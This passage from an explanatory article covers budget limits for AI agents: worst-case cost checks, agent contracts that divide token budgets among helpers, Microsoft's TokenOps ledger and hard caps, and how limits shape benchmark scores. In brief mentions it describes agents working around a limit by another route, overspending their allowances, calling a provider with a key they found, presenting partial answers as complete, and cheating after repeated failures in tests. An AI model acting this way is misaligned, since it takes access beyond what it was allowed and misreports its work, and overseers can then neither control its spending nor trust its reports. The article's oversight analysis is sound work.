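For example, an agent has a $2 budget, with 20 cents reserved for a final report. It has spent $1.70, and its next call could cost up to 15 cents. Past spending, the call and the reserve could total $2.05, so the software should refuse the call and use the reserve for the report. A check that counts only past spending would allow the call.

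Instructions that give an agent a limit should also say what to do when it is reached. "You have 50 searches" leaves open whether the agent may carry on by another route, so a clearer instruction is "After 50 searches, stop gathering material by any method and report what is missing." An agent could still ignore this, as Improvado's experience with its forbidden key suggests, but an overseer would have clear grounds for calling a later workaround a violation.

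### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent that can start helpers needs a limit that covers them. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose attaching a formal contract to each agent, which specifies its inputs, outputs, tools, resources, time, measure of success and conditions for stopping. An agent that delegates work writes a smaller contract for each helper. The central rule, which they call conservation, is that the helpers' budgets *b*₁, *b*₂, … may not add up to more than the parent's budget *B*:

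Σ *bⱼ* ≤ *B*.

One recommendation is that a parent agent hold back 10 to 15 percent of its token budget as a reserve and divide the rest among its helpers, either equally or by expected difficulty. For example, a parent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give 40,000 to a researcher, 30,000 to an analyst and 20,000 to a writer. If the researcher finishes after using 25,000, its other 15,000 go back to the reserve, which then holds 25,000 for any helper that runs short. The researcher could also have started two helpers of its own with 20,000 tokens each, but not 30,000 each, because their allowances come out of its 40,000. Adding more layers of helpers therefore can't increase the total budget.

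Ye and Tan tested the rule with a similar team of three on 50 research topics and report no violations. This result covers the allowances, which the software can add up before any work begins, but agents can still spend more than they are allowed. In one run, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. If the researcher in the example above had done the same and the other two agents had used their full allowances, the team would have spent 106,000 tokens out of 100,000, even though the allowances followed the rule. Guaranteeing the total requires a worst-case check before each call, or a reserve larger than any likely overrun.

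Their largest saving came from a different experiment, in which one agent wrote programs and another tested them and asked for revisions. On 70 problems, teams with a contract were limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and received updates on both. Teams without one had no token limit, up to six rounds and no information about resources. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The number of problems solved fell from 42 (60.0 percent) to 37 (52.9 percent), a difference that could be due to chance.

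An average run under contract used only 7 percent of its token allowance, so the token limit can rarely have stopped a run. The saving must have come mainly from the lower limit on rounds, from telling agents their limits, or from both. Ye and Tan changed these together, so the experiment doesn't show what disclosure contributes. Without a contract, token use had a standard deviation of about 73,000, twice the average, which means that a few very large runs accounted for a large part of the total and much of the saving. That is a good argument for some hard limit, even if most runs never come near it.

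### Knowing which agent spent the money

Microsoft built a system called TokenOps to show overseers where the money went when a run overspends, and describes an early bug in it. A research agent passed its findings to a second agent to summarise, and the two were supposed to share a $2 cap. Each agent's program kept its own count from zero, without access to the other's, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. This could happen even though the agents, unlike Khan's helpers, worked one after the other.

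Microsoft's solution was to give each run an identifier that accompanies every call, and to record all spending in one shared ledger, so the overseer can see what each agent and step cost. A monthly cap on a key can't provide this, because one key may serve many runs and one run may use several keys. However, the ledger records only calls that pass through Microsoft's software, so it would not include calls that a script made directly to a provider with a key it had found. Run-level accounting therefore also needs control over credentials.

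The system notifies an agent late instead of showing it a running count. When about 80 percent of the budget is used, it switches to a cheaper model and inserts the instruction "answer from what you have". At the cap, it refuses all further calls until an operator resumes the run. Ordinary code makes these decisions because Microsoft doesn't want a model deciding whether to stop itself. This also addresses part of the worry about disclosure, since an agent that knows its limit can't persuade the code to ignore it.

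In Microsoft's own test of 27 trials, average spending fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents per run, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The company acknowledges that a run can stay within a cost cap and still give a wrong answer. An agent told to answer from what it has may present a partial answer as complete, so it would be safer to also ask for a list of what is missing.

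### When the limit becomes part of the test

Evaluators are overseers too, and the limits they set affect what their tests measure. AGIBenchmark originally planned to use the widest output limits on its list. In development runs, these limits cut off successful work by models that reason at length by default, as 14 of the 15 tested did. Before the formal runs, AGIBenchmark raised both limits by one step, to 16,384 tokens per request and 98,304 per task. With the earlier limits, the scores would have partly measured how briefly each model reasons.

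Zhu and colleagues also based the time limits on the slowest model, which wrote about 7 tokens per second. At that speed, it would need nearly four hours to use its full token allowance. The limit was just over six hours, so slow hardware alone should seldom cause a failure. The researchers include runs that hit a limit in the results and record why each run ended, so readers can tell an agent that submitted a wrong answer from one that ran out of tokens.

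That distinction changes how to read another experiment by Ye and Tan, on 50 logic puzzles. With no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, a model solved 70 percent and timed out on 26 percent. With moderate reasoning and 90 seconds, it solved 86 percent and timed out on 10 percent. Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between resources and quality. But if a timeout counts as a failure, the model answered only two puzzles wrong in each condition, and the whole 16-point difference came from timeouts. A longer time limit might have helped as much as the extra reasoning did.

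Tight limits can hide differences altogether. Nabi and colleagues also tried a small model, which repaired 11 percent of the programs without a cap and none in 108 runs with one. In a safety test, a tight budget could also make an agent look more honest than it would in a longer job, because the run could end before repeated failures lead it to cheat.
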